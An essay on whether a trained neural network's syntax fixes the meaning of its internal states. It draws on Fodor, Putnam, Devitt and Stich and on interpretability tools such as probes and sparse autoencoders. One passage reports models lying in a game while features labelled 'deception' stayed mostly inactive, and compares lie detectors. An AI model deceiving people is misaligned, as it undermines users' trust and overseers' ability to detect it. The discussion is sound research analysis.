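# Whether the syntax of a neural network can fix what its internal states mean

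## What does it mean for a description of form to fix meaning?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the designers want. Once training ends, anyone who has the network's files can list every weight and, for a given input, every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do for a brain.

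The list leaves out what the internal states represent, which researchers want to know. For example, a pattern of activations in a language model might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, or for the fact that a piece of code is unsafe. Philosophers asked this kind of question about minds long before language models existed. Jerry Fodor held that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, and some readers have credited him with the further view that form supplies their meaning. The question here is whether form supplies meaning in a trained network.

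### One unit with two jobs

A single unit is enough to show the problem. Give it two inputs, each either low (0) or high (1), a weight of 1 on each input, and a threshold of 1.5:

output = 1 if (1 × input 1) + (1 × input 2) > 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

One high input gives a sum of 1, which is below the threshold. Two give a sum of 2, and the output goes high. The weights and the threshold stay fixed from one occasion to the next, while the activations change. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for large networks, where the weights would encode standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the activations would encode the currently active judgment.

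Suppose a locksmith installs the unit in a hallway, with a door sensor feeding input 1 and a window sensor feeding input 2. A nurse installs an exact copy in a clinic, where input 1 goes high if the patient has a fever and input 2 goes high if the patient has a cough.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | Output | In the hallway | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | low | door shut, window shut | no fever, no cough |
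| high | low | 1 | low | door open, window shut | fever, no cough |
| low | high | 1 | low | door shut, window open | no fever, cough |
| high | high | 2 | high | door open, window open | fever and cough |

The four columns on the left, together with the weights and the threshold, completely describe the unit's form, and they are the same for both copies. If the locksmith and the nurse swapped devices, neither would notice. The sequence of highs and lows will usually differ between the two places, but it could be exactly the same.

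Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the same table for an AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The 1s and 0s can stand for on and off, bright and dim, or high and low voltage, and the structure doesn't determine which reading is right, or whether the circuit represents anything at all. Swapping which voltage counts as "true" turns the AND into an OR. Their larger conclusion, that what language models write has no meaning, depends on further premises about speakers' intentions, but the point about the table does not.

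A syntactic description covers a system's states and the transitions between them without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. For a network, it consists of the weights, the activations and the update rules. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explained the idea through games. A formal system has tokens, a starting position and permitted moves, and nothing in the outside world affects which moves are legal. He matched peg solitaire, position for position, with a game of moving 33 dominoes between two baskets, and so showed that the two are formally the same game. For Haugeland, meaning is not part of a formal system as such, because meaning relates the tokens to the world outside the system.

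The difference between form and meaning does not show that form cannot determine meaning. A rectangle's area is different from its sides, yet the sides determine it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle treats it as a simple logical truth both that syntax differs from semantics and that syntax does not suffice for semantics. The first claim needs no further argument, but the second has to be supported by a case, such as the hallway or the clinic.

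### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or mathematical item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the hallway example, the high state of input 1 is a vehicle, and its content is that the door is open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that vehicles causally affect one another and eventually produce behaviour, while the content is the outside condition that makes sense of what they do.

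A state with content can be wrong, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists this possibility of error among the requirements for representation. If the door sensor jams and input 1 goes high while the door is shut, the state is inaccurate. In the clinic, the same state is accurate if the patient on the bed has a fever. So one copy can be accurate and the other inaccurate even though all their numbers are the same.

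In a real network, the vehicle is often something other than a single unit. It may be a direction or a region in activation space, where each point is one possible pattern of activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, call such items features, but they use the word inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits, all of which are at least vehicles. A blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that a well-known 2020 article on image classifiers uses "features" both for things inside the network, which weights connect, and for things in the picture, such as the heads of dogs. It is more sensible to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as a unit and label.

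The term "representation" can also mislead. In machine learning it can mean any internal activity, so every network has representations by definition and the question about content never arises. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that the term has become too loose to pick out anything of theoretical interest.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The form fixes the meaning" can express at least three different claims.

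- (a) Form alone determines content. Two systems with the same syntactic description have states with the same contents, wherever they are and whatever their past.
- (b) Within one system, in its given surroundings, no two states differ in content without differing in form.
- (c) An investigator who already knows a good deal about the world can recover content from form.

The threshold unit is a counterexample to (a). A defender of (a) could fairly object that the unit has no content of its own, only what the locksmith and the nurse gave it. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, calls such content derived, like that of words on a page, and people can reassign it at will. But perhaps form determines original content, which is the content a system's states have for the system itself.

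Two thought experiments suggest that a system's internal form does not fix what its states mean. In Hilary Putnam's, which Chalmers applies to AI, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemistry. A person there could be internally identical to one of us, yet her word "water" would refer to the other liquid. Block imagines that particles in a swamp come together by chance into a duplicate of your brain. The duplicate goes through the same process your brain does when you think that Bernini vandalized the Pantheon. But no information about Bernini or the Pantheon has ever reached it, and Block denies that it is thinking that thought. Neither case involves anyone assigning meanings from outside. Both rest on judgments about imagined situations, and not everyone shares those judgments.

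A defender of (a) could restrict it to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a system, unlike wide content, which depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. Chalmers holds that mental states have both, and that for many purposes "the clear liquid around here" will do in place of "water". If he is right, (a) is false of wide content but might still be true of narrow content. The threshold unit's narrow content would then be at most something like "two conditions both hold", which is all that the hallway and the clinic have in common. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not grant even that, because they hold that a gate expresses "and" only if its inputs already express propositions (things that can be true or false).

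Claim (b) is much easier to satisfy. If the unit stays in the hallway with its wiring unchanged, input 1 high means that the door is open and input 1 low means that it is shut, so the unit cannot switch between these contents without changing state. The clinic is irrelevant because (b) compares states of one system in one setting. The weights are equal, however, so the pairs high–low and low–high are interchangeable in the arithmetic, even though one means an open door and the other an open window. They differ in form only if the description keeps track of which input is which. Someone who counted interchangeable states as formally the same would have to give up (b) as well.

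Claim (c) concerns what an investigator can find out. Suppose she has only a log of the unit's activations and knows that it came from one of the two places. She also knows that fevers last for days and that front doors open and shut often. If input 1 switches on and off forty times between breakfast and dinner, she will conclude that the log came from the hallway, and she will almost certainly be right. But she needs her knowledge of doors and fevers to reach that conclusion, and that knowledge is not part of the log's form. Even then, the log does not determine the answer, because a patient with a very unusual fever could have produced the same log.

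This is roughly the position of an interpretability researcher. Chalmers takes his model from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined an interpreter who has all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In the version for AI, the interpreter starts from the computational facts (structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history), adds the relevant facts about the environment, and works out the system's beliefs and goals. The facts about the environment distinguish this from (a). The interpreter also needs a theory that connects all these facts to contents, and Chalmers grants that nobody has anything close to a complete one.

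If form alone determines content, then content cannot vary within a single system while form stays the same, so (a) implies (b). But (a) does not imply (c), since form might determine content in a way that nobody can work out. Success at (c) is no evidence for (a) until someone has checked how much of the answer came from the investigator.

People have a lot of freedom in interpreting a device, but its form still sets limits. Block discusses Searle's suggestion that a wall is running a word processor under some interpretation, because some of its states can always be read as the right symbols. Block replies that a computer must have the right structure for the calculations it could have performed as well as for the one it did perform, and a wall or a rock does not. In the hallway example, once input 1 stands for the door, input 2 for the window, and "high" for "open", the arithmetic determines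 that the output goes high exactly when both are open.

So form can carry an interpretation from the inputs to the output, but it does not supply the interpretation of the inputs. Haugeland's often-repeated line that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself is about a system that already has an interpretation, with true axioms and rules that preserve truth, although out of context it sounds like (a). *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026), a formal treatment of the design behind most language models, makes the same distinction. It states that a formal interpretation assigns referents to vectors, but neither creates content nor explains why an assigned referent is the correct one.

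### Labels on formal objects

Nobody can trace a large language model's internal states back to objects in the world by following its wiring, so researchers use other tools. One is a probe, a small model they train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether the input picture shows a cat. If the probe predicts well, the activations carry information about cats, though the network may not use it.

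In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and observe what changes downstream. They may delete an activation, replace it with one from another run, or shift the activations along a chosen direction.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the underlying picture, in which every concept has its own vector and the network's state is the sum of the vectors for the active concepts. Chalmers reports that in a 2024 application to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable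 when Claude itself interpreted them.

These methods produce a formal object, either a direction or a unit with an index number, which is put into words only afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a typical procedure: collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, summarise them, and have a language model propose a short label. The paper treats these labels as "anchors" for interpretation rather than definitive names. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) observes that if a label names a content, the feature should respond to that content however it is written. The study tests this by rewording sentences and changing their script. If a "fever" feature stops activating when the same Russian sentence is written in Latin letters, the label "fever" is not quite accurate.

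*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features by the evidence they need. A property may be decodable from the activations even if nobody has identified the direction that encodes it, and finding the direction does not by itself show how the network uses it. This grading leaves open what it would mean for a feature's label to be correct.

This matters little for "fever", but some labels are meant to support decisions about safety. Chalmers points out that a system which believes that a war has broken out is very different from one which has a war as its goal, though both involve the same proposition. To label a state "believes that p" is therefore to claim more than that p is somehow present. The label "deception" is even harder to justify, because on the standard philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to intentionally cause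 someone to have a false belief, and whether language models have intentions is disputed. The label is also ambiguous, since a feature may respond to texts about deception or be active when the model itself is deceiving someone, and either can happen without the other. Chalmers similarly notes, of a feature labelled "sycophancy", that a model can flatter without having any concept of flattery.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a case of this. Models lied in a game that gave them a reason to, but features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Information about the lying may well have been somewhere in the network. For another set of lies, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that detectors using sparse-autoencoder features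 from Gemma-2-27B did about as well as detectors using its raw activations, or slightly worse.

Perhaps, then, the labels in the game were wrong. Or perhaps they were right, and the features do represent deception as a topic, but a model can lie without that topic coming up, just as people can. The recorded activations are the same in both cases. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what makes a label correct, whether it is the texts that activate the feature, its effects on what the model does next, its place among the other features, or the training that produced it.

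## What did Fodor leave to syntax, and what to the world?

Fodor's theory of mind has to explain how thoughts cause other thoughts and eventually behaviour, and why a thought is about one thing and not another. He used syntax to explain how thoughts have these effects. He looked to the world to explain what thoughts are about, although his views on how the world determines this changed a good deal between 1980 and 1994.

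### Representations and their forms

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor separates two doctrines. According to the representational theory of mind, having a thought means standing in some relation to a mental representation. If you think that Marvin is melancholy, you have a representation with that content, and your relation to it makes this a case of thinking rather than hoping or doubting. Psychologists can therefore vary the content (you think that Sam is melancholy) or the relation (you merely suspect that Marvin is).

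The computational theory of mind adds to this an account of how thinking works, on which mental processes are operations on the forms of representations. Fodor calls this restriction the formality condition: mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties of the mental representations" they operate on.

Fodor admits that he can't define "formal". It is close to "syntactic", but rotating a mental image is also a formal operation, and an image has no obvious grammar. So he describes formal operations as those specified without mentioning semantic properties such as truth. Since nobody has a full list of these properties, the notion has to remain "intuitive and metaphoric". In his metaphor, formal operations apply to representations because of something like their shapes.

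The formality condition is vague, but it rules out a lot. You can't know something false or see something that isn't there, so knowing and seeing both depend on how the world is. According to Fodor, a psychologist who accepts the condition can study belief but has to leave knowledge and perception to others.

A trained network meets the condition easily. In the threshold unit of the hallway example, the door affects the sum only through whether an input is 1 or 0. Adding billions of weights doesn't change this. Fodor was thinking of symbols structured like sentences, and he and Zenon Pylyshyn later argued that networks lack such structure. But arithmetic, like any operation on symbols, doesn't depend on truth or reference.

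### A program with false beliefs

To show what the condition implies, Fodor compares the mind to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He adds "oracles", devices that act as its senses by writing information about the surroundings on the tape. Once the symbols are on the tape, the computation depends only on their form. It would run the same way whether they were written by a reliable sensor or by a demon with a typewriter who wanted to deceive the machine. Fodor calls the resulting approach methodological solipsism, a phrase he takes from Putnam. A methodological solipsist describes mental states as if it made no difference whether anything exists outside the mind, but does not share the solipsist's belief that nothing does.

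Fodor's real-life example is a 1971 program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The program acted as if it could arrange blocks on request and report where they were and where they had been. It also made simple plans and discussed all this in something like English. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Fodor concludes that all the machine's beliefs were false and that this had no effect on its processing.

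Fodor may not be entitled to call the states of Winograd's program "beliefs". A few lines later he discusses a machine that answers baseball questions and types that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games. He denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. In his view, the programmer may take the printed words to refer to Roberts, but the machine has no access to that interpretation. If that is right, then Winograd's program presumably had no beliefs about blocks either, and its states were true or false only as Winograd interpreted them. The Winograd example still supports Fodor's point, because the processing is the same whether the states are false or have no content at all.

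Fodor had used a related example in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), following a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey. One program simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess, yet a machine goes through exactly the same internal steps whichever program it runs. Rapaport (2015) quotes the central phrase of this example in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* and asks whether what Fodor calls two programs are two algorithms or only one.

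Rapaport gives two real examples of something like this. One is a method for analysing X-ray data that also solves Sudoku puzzles, though only after a few modifications. The closer one is an anecdote he heard from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists trying to work out a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of algebra. Everything they said made sense to him as mathematics. When he told them the solution in terms of lattices, they understood it as chemistry.

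Rapaport also uses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. Two computers run the same short program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but one uses base ten and the other base thirteen. Both receive the numerals "115" and "20". The base-ten machine prints "5", which is correct. If the base-thirteen machine handles the numerals in the same way, it also prints "5". But in base thirteen the numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so its answer is wrong even though both machines performed the same operations on the same numerals.

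Fodor supports the formality condition for minds mainly by citing the success of the research that assumes it, but he also sketches a more general argument. The instructions "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "If you believe it is raining, take an umbrella" require different actions when you are mistaken about the weather, yet you can't follow them in different ways. Once you have done everything you can to find out whether it is raining, you have formed your belief, and you can't then separately check whether it is true. So no mental operation could start only when a belief is true, as opposed to when the thinker holds it. This argument limits what can set off a mental process, but it doesn't address what makes the belief a belief about rain.

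### Different contents, different forms

Fodor concludes from the formality condition that two of a thinker's attitudes of the same type, such as two beliefs, can differ in content only if they are relations to formally distinct representations. This is claim (b) of the previous section, applied to a thinker's beliefs.

Fodor argued from behaviour that beliefs about the same thing can differ in form. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that the Morning Star rises in the east without believing it of the Evening Star, and the two beliefs would lead her to do different things. If mental processes respond only to form, the beliefs must differ in form to have these different effects. Similarly, Jocasta is Oedipus's mother, but how he acts towards her depends on whether the representation in his head is "Jocasta" or "my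 mother".

As Fodor says, the argument covers only differences in content that can affect behaviour. It lets us infer a difference in form from a difference in content, but we can't infer sameness of content from sameness of form, at least when we compare one thinker with another.

Fodor himself supplies counterexamples to claim (a), that form alone determines content. Misha knows that Sam feels faint, and thinks "he feels faint". Alfred knows that Misha feels faint, and also thinks "he feels faint". Misha's thought is about Sam, but Alfred's is about Misha. This difference might come from something else in their heads, since Misha could go on to say whom he meant. Fodor answers that two people who each think "I'm ill" could be alike in everything inside their heads. Each would still be thinking about himself, so one thought could be true and the other false.

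Fodor is inclined to say both that Misha and Alfred are having the same thought and that they are not. Two people who each think "I'm ill" tend to behave alike, and to explain this a psychologist needs a sense in which they believe the same thing. But if one belief is true and the other false, there must also be a sense in which they believe different things. Fodor recommends keeping both ways of counting beliefs, and for most of the article he counts them by form.

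Words like "he" also cause some trouble for claim (b). If Misha thinks "he feels faint" about Sam on Monday and about Alfred on Tuesday, a single thinker has had two thoughts with the same form and different contents. We can save (b) by counting the change from Sam to Alfred as a change in Misha's surroundings, but then the surroundings partly determine what he thinks. Fodor says only that sorting thoughts by content is compatible with the formality condition "plus or minus a bit".

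### Twin Earth

Putnam's thought experiment about the distant planet, which came up earlier, was published in 1975 and became the standard argument that the contents of thoughts depend on more than what is in the head. In Fodor's retelling the planet has the name "Yon", and the argument goes like this:

1. Yon is very much like Earth. It even has a city indistinguishable from Boston, whose inhabitants speak something indistinguishable from English.
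2. Every Bostonian has a duplicate there with the same neural structure, down to the smallest particles.
3. The liquid that people on Earth call "water" is H2O. The liquid that people on Yon call "water" has a different chemical structure, XYZ.
4. A Bostonian who thinks that water is wet is thinking about H2O, because that is what water is. Her duplicate has never had a thought about H2O. What she thinks about is XYZ.
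5. So two people can be alike on the inside and have thoughts about different things.

Putnam divided psychological states into "narrow" and "wide". A state is narrow if someone can be in it without anyone or anything else existing. Jealousy is wide, because you must have a neighbour to be jealous of your neighbour. Thinking about water is also wide.

If Putnam is right, claim (a) fails for what thoughts refer to, but claim (b) survives. Not everyone accepts step 4. Fodor points out that you could count XYZ as another kind of water, in which case there is water on Yon.

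Putnam thought the example counted against methodological solipsism, but Fodor used it to argue in favour. He agreed that something in the world fixes what our representations are about. His thoughts about Robin Roberts are about Roberts because of how the two men are causally situated. But Fodor doubted that anyone could make a science of such facts. A science needs laws, and laws hold of things only under the right descriptions. There may be laws about salt described as sodium chloride, but there are none about salt described as what Granny likes with her herring. A psychologist could therefore state the laws connecting salt with thoughts about salt only after chemists had found the right description of salt, and for thoughts about everything else she would have to wait for the rest of science. He concluded that a psychology of form was the only psychology we were likely to get.

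Fodor was pessimistic about a theory of the relation between thought and world, but he did not doubt that the relation exists or that it fixes reference. He later took up the project he had called hopeless and proposed a causal condition, asymmetric dependence, for when a symbol means one thing and not another.

### Narrow content in 1987, and after

By *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor wanted psychological laws to mention content, and he wanted the Bostonian and her duplicate to fall under the same laws. He therefore needed a kind of content that they share. Devitt (1991) sets out Fodor's proposal in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*. Wide content is a term's extension, the things it applies to. Narrow content is a function from contexts to extensions, so it gives an extension once you specify where the thinker is. The narrow content of "water" gives H2O for Earth and XYZ for Yon. Both women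 have the same function, but they think about different things because they are on different planets.

The threshold unit could have narrow content of this kind. The function maps the high state of input 1 to an open door if the unit is in the hallway, and to a fever if it is in the clinic. Both copies share this function, but it is very different from an ordinary meaning, because the state can't be right or wrong about anything until we specify where the unit is.

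Devitt gives a reason to doubt that (a) holds for narrow content, a question the previous section left open. The narrow content of the name "Maggie" is a function that gives Maggie on Earth and Twin Maggie on Twin Earth. A symbol can't have this function merely because of its relations to other symbols. Its links to people outside the system matter too, or at least the links it would have in each place. For the unit, we worked out the function by asking what the sensors would respond to in each building, and nobody could get that from the weight and the threshold.

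Devitt also complains that he can't see how such functions could cause anything. If narrow content were a symbol's role in thinking and acting, its causal importance would be clear. Fodor refused to identify the two because he thought that this leads to holism, the view that the meaning of each thought depends on all the others. He was charged with cutting the tie between believing something and behaving accordingly, and replied that no belief predicts behaviour on its own, since what you do also depends on your other beliefs and desires. That is true, but Devitt answers that changing one belief while holding everything else fixed changes the behaviour, and a theory of content ought to account for that. Devitt seems to have the stronger argument.

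Fodor returned to the subject in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) describes the book's central problem as whether the old picture of thinking as computation is compatible with a newer view that content is information, a relation between brain and world. If content is such a relation, the function that the Bostonian shares with her duplicate is at most an ingredient of content, because by itself it relates neither of them to any particular liquid. But then the processes in her head respond to form while the contents depend partly on the world, so something has to keep form and content matched, as the door sensor in the hallway does only while it works.

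### Stich drops the content

Stephen Stich, a philosopher of psychology, thought in 1983 that if mental processes respond only to form, it would be simpler for psychologists to describe them by form and leave content out. On his syntactic theory of mind, as Devitt quotes it, we can match a person's cognitive states to abstract syntactic objects. We can then use the syntactic properties of those objects to describe how the states interact, how stimuli produce them and how they produce behaviour. The laws of psychology would refer only to syntax. Stich thus treated meaning as unnecessary to psychology, without claiming that form supplies it.

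Stich was also puzzled that Fodor said both that psychological laws apply to mental states because of their content and that mental processes have access only to form. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that Stich had missed the distinction between a law and the mechanism that implements it. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but the genetic explanation of how this happens never mentions tallness. In the same way, laws about content can be true while the mechanisms underneath them are purely syntactic. In an unpublished passage that Devitt cites, Fodor adds that different computations may produce the same psychological effect. States that fall under one law about content could then have quite different forms, in which case nobody could rewrite the law in terms of syntax.

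*Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) quotes Fodor's remark that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

Dietrich (1989) raised a different objection to Stich, arguing that a computational psychology must itself posit mental states and interpret them. The AND-gate in the previous section gives this some support, because it is an OR-gate on another reading of its voltages. Stich could answer that he doesn't need to choose a reading, since a table of high and low voltages is enough to predict what the device does. But then it is less clear that he is still describing the device as a computer.

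### What Devitt means by "formal"

Devitt thinks Fodor's reply to Stich fails, and that loose use of the word "formal" hides the failure. Fodor treats "formal", "syntactic" and "nonsemantic" as rough synonyms. Devitt distinguishes three kinds of property a symbol can have.

| Kind of property | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | the symbol's own physical make-up | being a certain pattern of on-off switches |
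| Syntactic | its relations to other symbols in the system | being a noun, or an if–then sentence |
| Narrow semantic | its relations to other symbols and to inputs, and perhaps outputs | meaning "echidna" and not "platypus" |

Two sentences can share syntactic properties without sharing formal ones, and the reverse. A spoken sentence and a written one may have the same syntax and nothing physical in common. Two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" look the same but may differ in syntax, since Dad may be doing the cooking in one and being cooked in the other.

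Devitt also argues that discussions of "mental processes" usually consider only the steps from one thought to another. Syntax explains these steps well. For example, people who believe an if–then sentence and its "if" part tend to infer the "then" part, and we can state this law without saying what the sentences are about. But psychology also has to explain how the sight of Maggie produces thoughts about Maggie, and how thoughts produce actions. Maggie is not a symbol, so she has no syntactic relations to anything. A law about how seeing her produces thoughts about her has to mention a property that those thoughts have partly because of their links to things outside the system of symbols, and syntax leaves such properties out by definition. Devitt rejects the comparison with tallness for the same reason. Although genes may implement tallness, syntax alone can't implement the property of referring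 to Maggie.

The charge that Fodor runs the terms together is not entirely fair to his 1980 article. He separates "formal" from "syntactic" there, using the example of the rotated image, and warns in a footnote that people also use "formal" to mean "explicit". But he doesn't distinguish, as Devitt does, between a symbol's own make-up and its relations to other symbols, and his reply to Stich needs some account of which he means.

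The article suggests a possible defence on perception. The oracle turns events in the surroundings into marks on the tape, and computation begins with those marks. Physics then covers the step from the world to the tape, so syntax doesn't have to. Devitt considers a view like this and objects that laws running from physically described inputs to thoughts are not psychological laws, since they connect psychology with physics. He may be right, but this is largely a dispute about where psychology begins. Devitt and Fodor agree that syntactic relations among symbols do not connect a thought to Maggie. In the hallway, the wire from the door sensor provides the corresponding connection, and that wire is not among the unit's weights.

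### Did Fodor have a syntactic theory of content?

In 1980 Fodor speculated that we might reconstruct aspects of content as aspects of form, for the purpose of explaining behaviour. He meant that wherever a difference in content affects what someone does, we can expect to find a difference in form, though out of context the remark is easy to mistake for claim (a). Differences in form could distinguish contents in the way that unique shelf numbers distinguish the books in a library, where nobody could learn from a number what its book was about.

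The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* attributes to him the view that mental representations have both a syntax and a compositional semantics, so the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. Syntax therefore contributes to content. "Sam pities Marvin" and "Marvin pities Sam" have the same parts but differ in meaning because of their arrangement, although the arrangement doesn't determine whom "Sam" refers to.

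Conceptual-role semantics, the view that a symbol's meaning is its role among the system's other symbols, is the closest thing to a syntactic theory of content. *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey 2018) lists the rejection of this view among Fodor's main proposals. Fodor and Ernest Lepore later argued against Paul Churchland's version of it for neural networks. Fodor's own syntactic theory was about mental processes. Applied to a neural network, it would explain how one pattern of activations leads to the next. To find the contents of the network's simplest states, we would have to look at how the network is connected to the world.

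## What counts as the syntax of a trained network?

A list of a network's weights, activations and update rules describes the network completely, but it doesn't divide the network into vehicles, the states that carry content. The symbols on the tape of Fodor's Turing machine are already separate, whereas a layer of a language model is a list of thousands of numbers with no such divisions marked. Someone who claims that form fixes the content of the state that stands for fever first has to say which of those numbers, or which pattern in them, is that state.

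### Neurons, directions and regions

The simplest candidate is the single unit, or neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls this the local representation hypothesis. He notes that some neurons seem to encode a specific concept, but many others match no concept that people can identify. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, takes the vehicles of representation to be patterns of activation across a whole layer, because training teaches a network to transform such patterns into one another.

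The most popular candidate is the direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state it, a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on this occasion. Suppose a layer has two units, and the direction for "duck" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "capybara" is (0.8, −0.6). A picture with a duck at strength 2 and a capybara at strength 1 gives the activations (2, 1). To recover the duck's strength, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the duck's direction and add the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. We couldn't get this from either unit alone. The first unit, for example, would also be at 2 if there were no duck and a capybara at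 strength 2.5.

A layer can have more features than units if their directions are nearly at right angles and only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and sparse autoencoders search for such directions. A sparse feature is therefore a direction too, with the added assumption that it is usually inactive.

The weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, has a lot of evidence behind it. The strong form is that they represent everything this way. People often add that each direction has a single meaning we can understand, and the combination is sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a long enough catalogue of directions would describe everything the network represents, and someone who thinks syntax fixes meaning would know exactly where to look for the vehicles of meaning.

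One reason to doubt that a catalogue of directions is the network's syntax is that the catalogue depends partly on the size of the autoencoder that produces it. For example, a network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A larger autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, and an extremely large one could learn a direction for every picture in the data.

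A direction may also have no meaning by itself. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might use a direction for one, but the counter matches nothing in the program's input or output. We would understand the counter only if we already understood the program.

A network may know something without having a state that stands for it. A chess program could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but it then needs some way of applying the rule, and this can't always be another stored rule. At some point the program has to be disposed to move knights correctly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Similarly, if a program picks one move over another after searching hundreds of continuations, there may be no state that represents the reason for its choice.

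These arguments about what networks might do are hard to test, because a network with no direction for something looks much like one with a direction that nobody has managed to interpret. But we can find a counterexample in a small enough network. *One axis and two features*, a blog post, describes a puzzle network that detects eight features. For seven of them, the sign of the activation along a direction in a 64-unit layer shows whether the feature is present. No such direction works for the eighth, because the network encodes it by distance.

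Regions of activation space are a third candidate. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes that the vehicles of content are polytopes, or flat-sided regions. Townsend (2023) illustrates the proposal with two hidden units whose activations are h₁ and h₂. The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3. The line where this sum is 0 divides the plane of activations into two regions, and each region is a vehicle.

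For the content of a region, Azhar looks at how strongly each class of input goes with it. The measure is

P(class, region) × log₂ [P(class, region) ÷ (P(class) × P(region))]

and the class with the highest score wins. Say there are ten inputs, five of each class, and all five A's and one stray B land in the first region. Class A scores 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.37, and class B scores about −0.16. The region therefore means A, and the stray B is a case of misrepresentation.

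This is a good result, since a state with content has to be capable of error. But the probabilities come from the inputs, so although Azhar's vehicles are syntactic, his way of giving them content is not. The weights fix the boundary of the region, and they would fix the same boundary if the inputs were of an entirely different kind.

Regions are also difficult to use in practice for language models, many of which rescale their activations at every layer by a factor that depends on everything currently active. A commenter on *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, a post about describing networks by such regions, points out that rescaling could move a state into a different polytope. In Townsend's example, the activations (−0.1, −0.02) give a positive sum, 0.04. Tripling both activations keeps the direction the same but lowers the sum to −0.48, which puts the state on the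 other side of the line. The commenter suggests that rescaling would push networks towards using directions. According to *On polytopes*, listing all the polytopes of a network is also intractable.

### Different weights, same function

Some of the numbers in a network are arbitrary, whichever vehicle we choose. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Here are three versions of this network.

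| Version | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | Hidden activations at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, 2x − 2) | max(0, x + 1) | 4h₁ + h₂ | (2, 3) | 11 |
| Units swapped | max(0, x + 1) | max(0, 2x − 2) | h₁ + 4h₂ | (3, 2) | 11 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | max(0, 4x − 4) | max(0, x + 1) | 2h₁ + h₂ | (4, 3) | 11 |

In the second version, the hidden units have swapped places, along with their connections. The third version doubles unit 1's incoming weight and bias (the constant added to its sum) and halves its outgoing weight. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so halving the outgoing weight cancels the change exactly. All three versions give the same output for every x, not just for x = 2. The same rescaling works with any positive factor, and a layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's output.

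If content depends only on the function a network computes (which output it gives for each input), then a unit's index number can't matter to content, and neither can the absolute size of a ReLU unit's activation or weights. These differ between the three versions, which all compute the same function.

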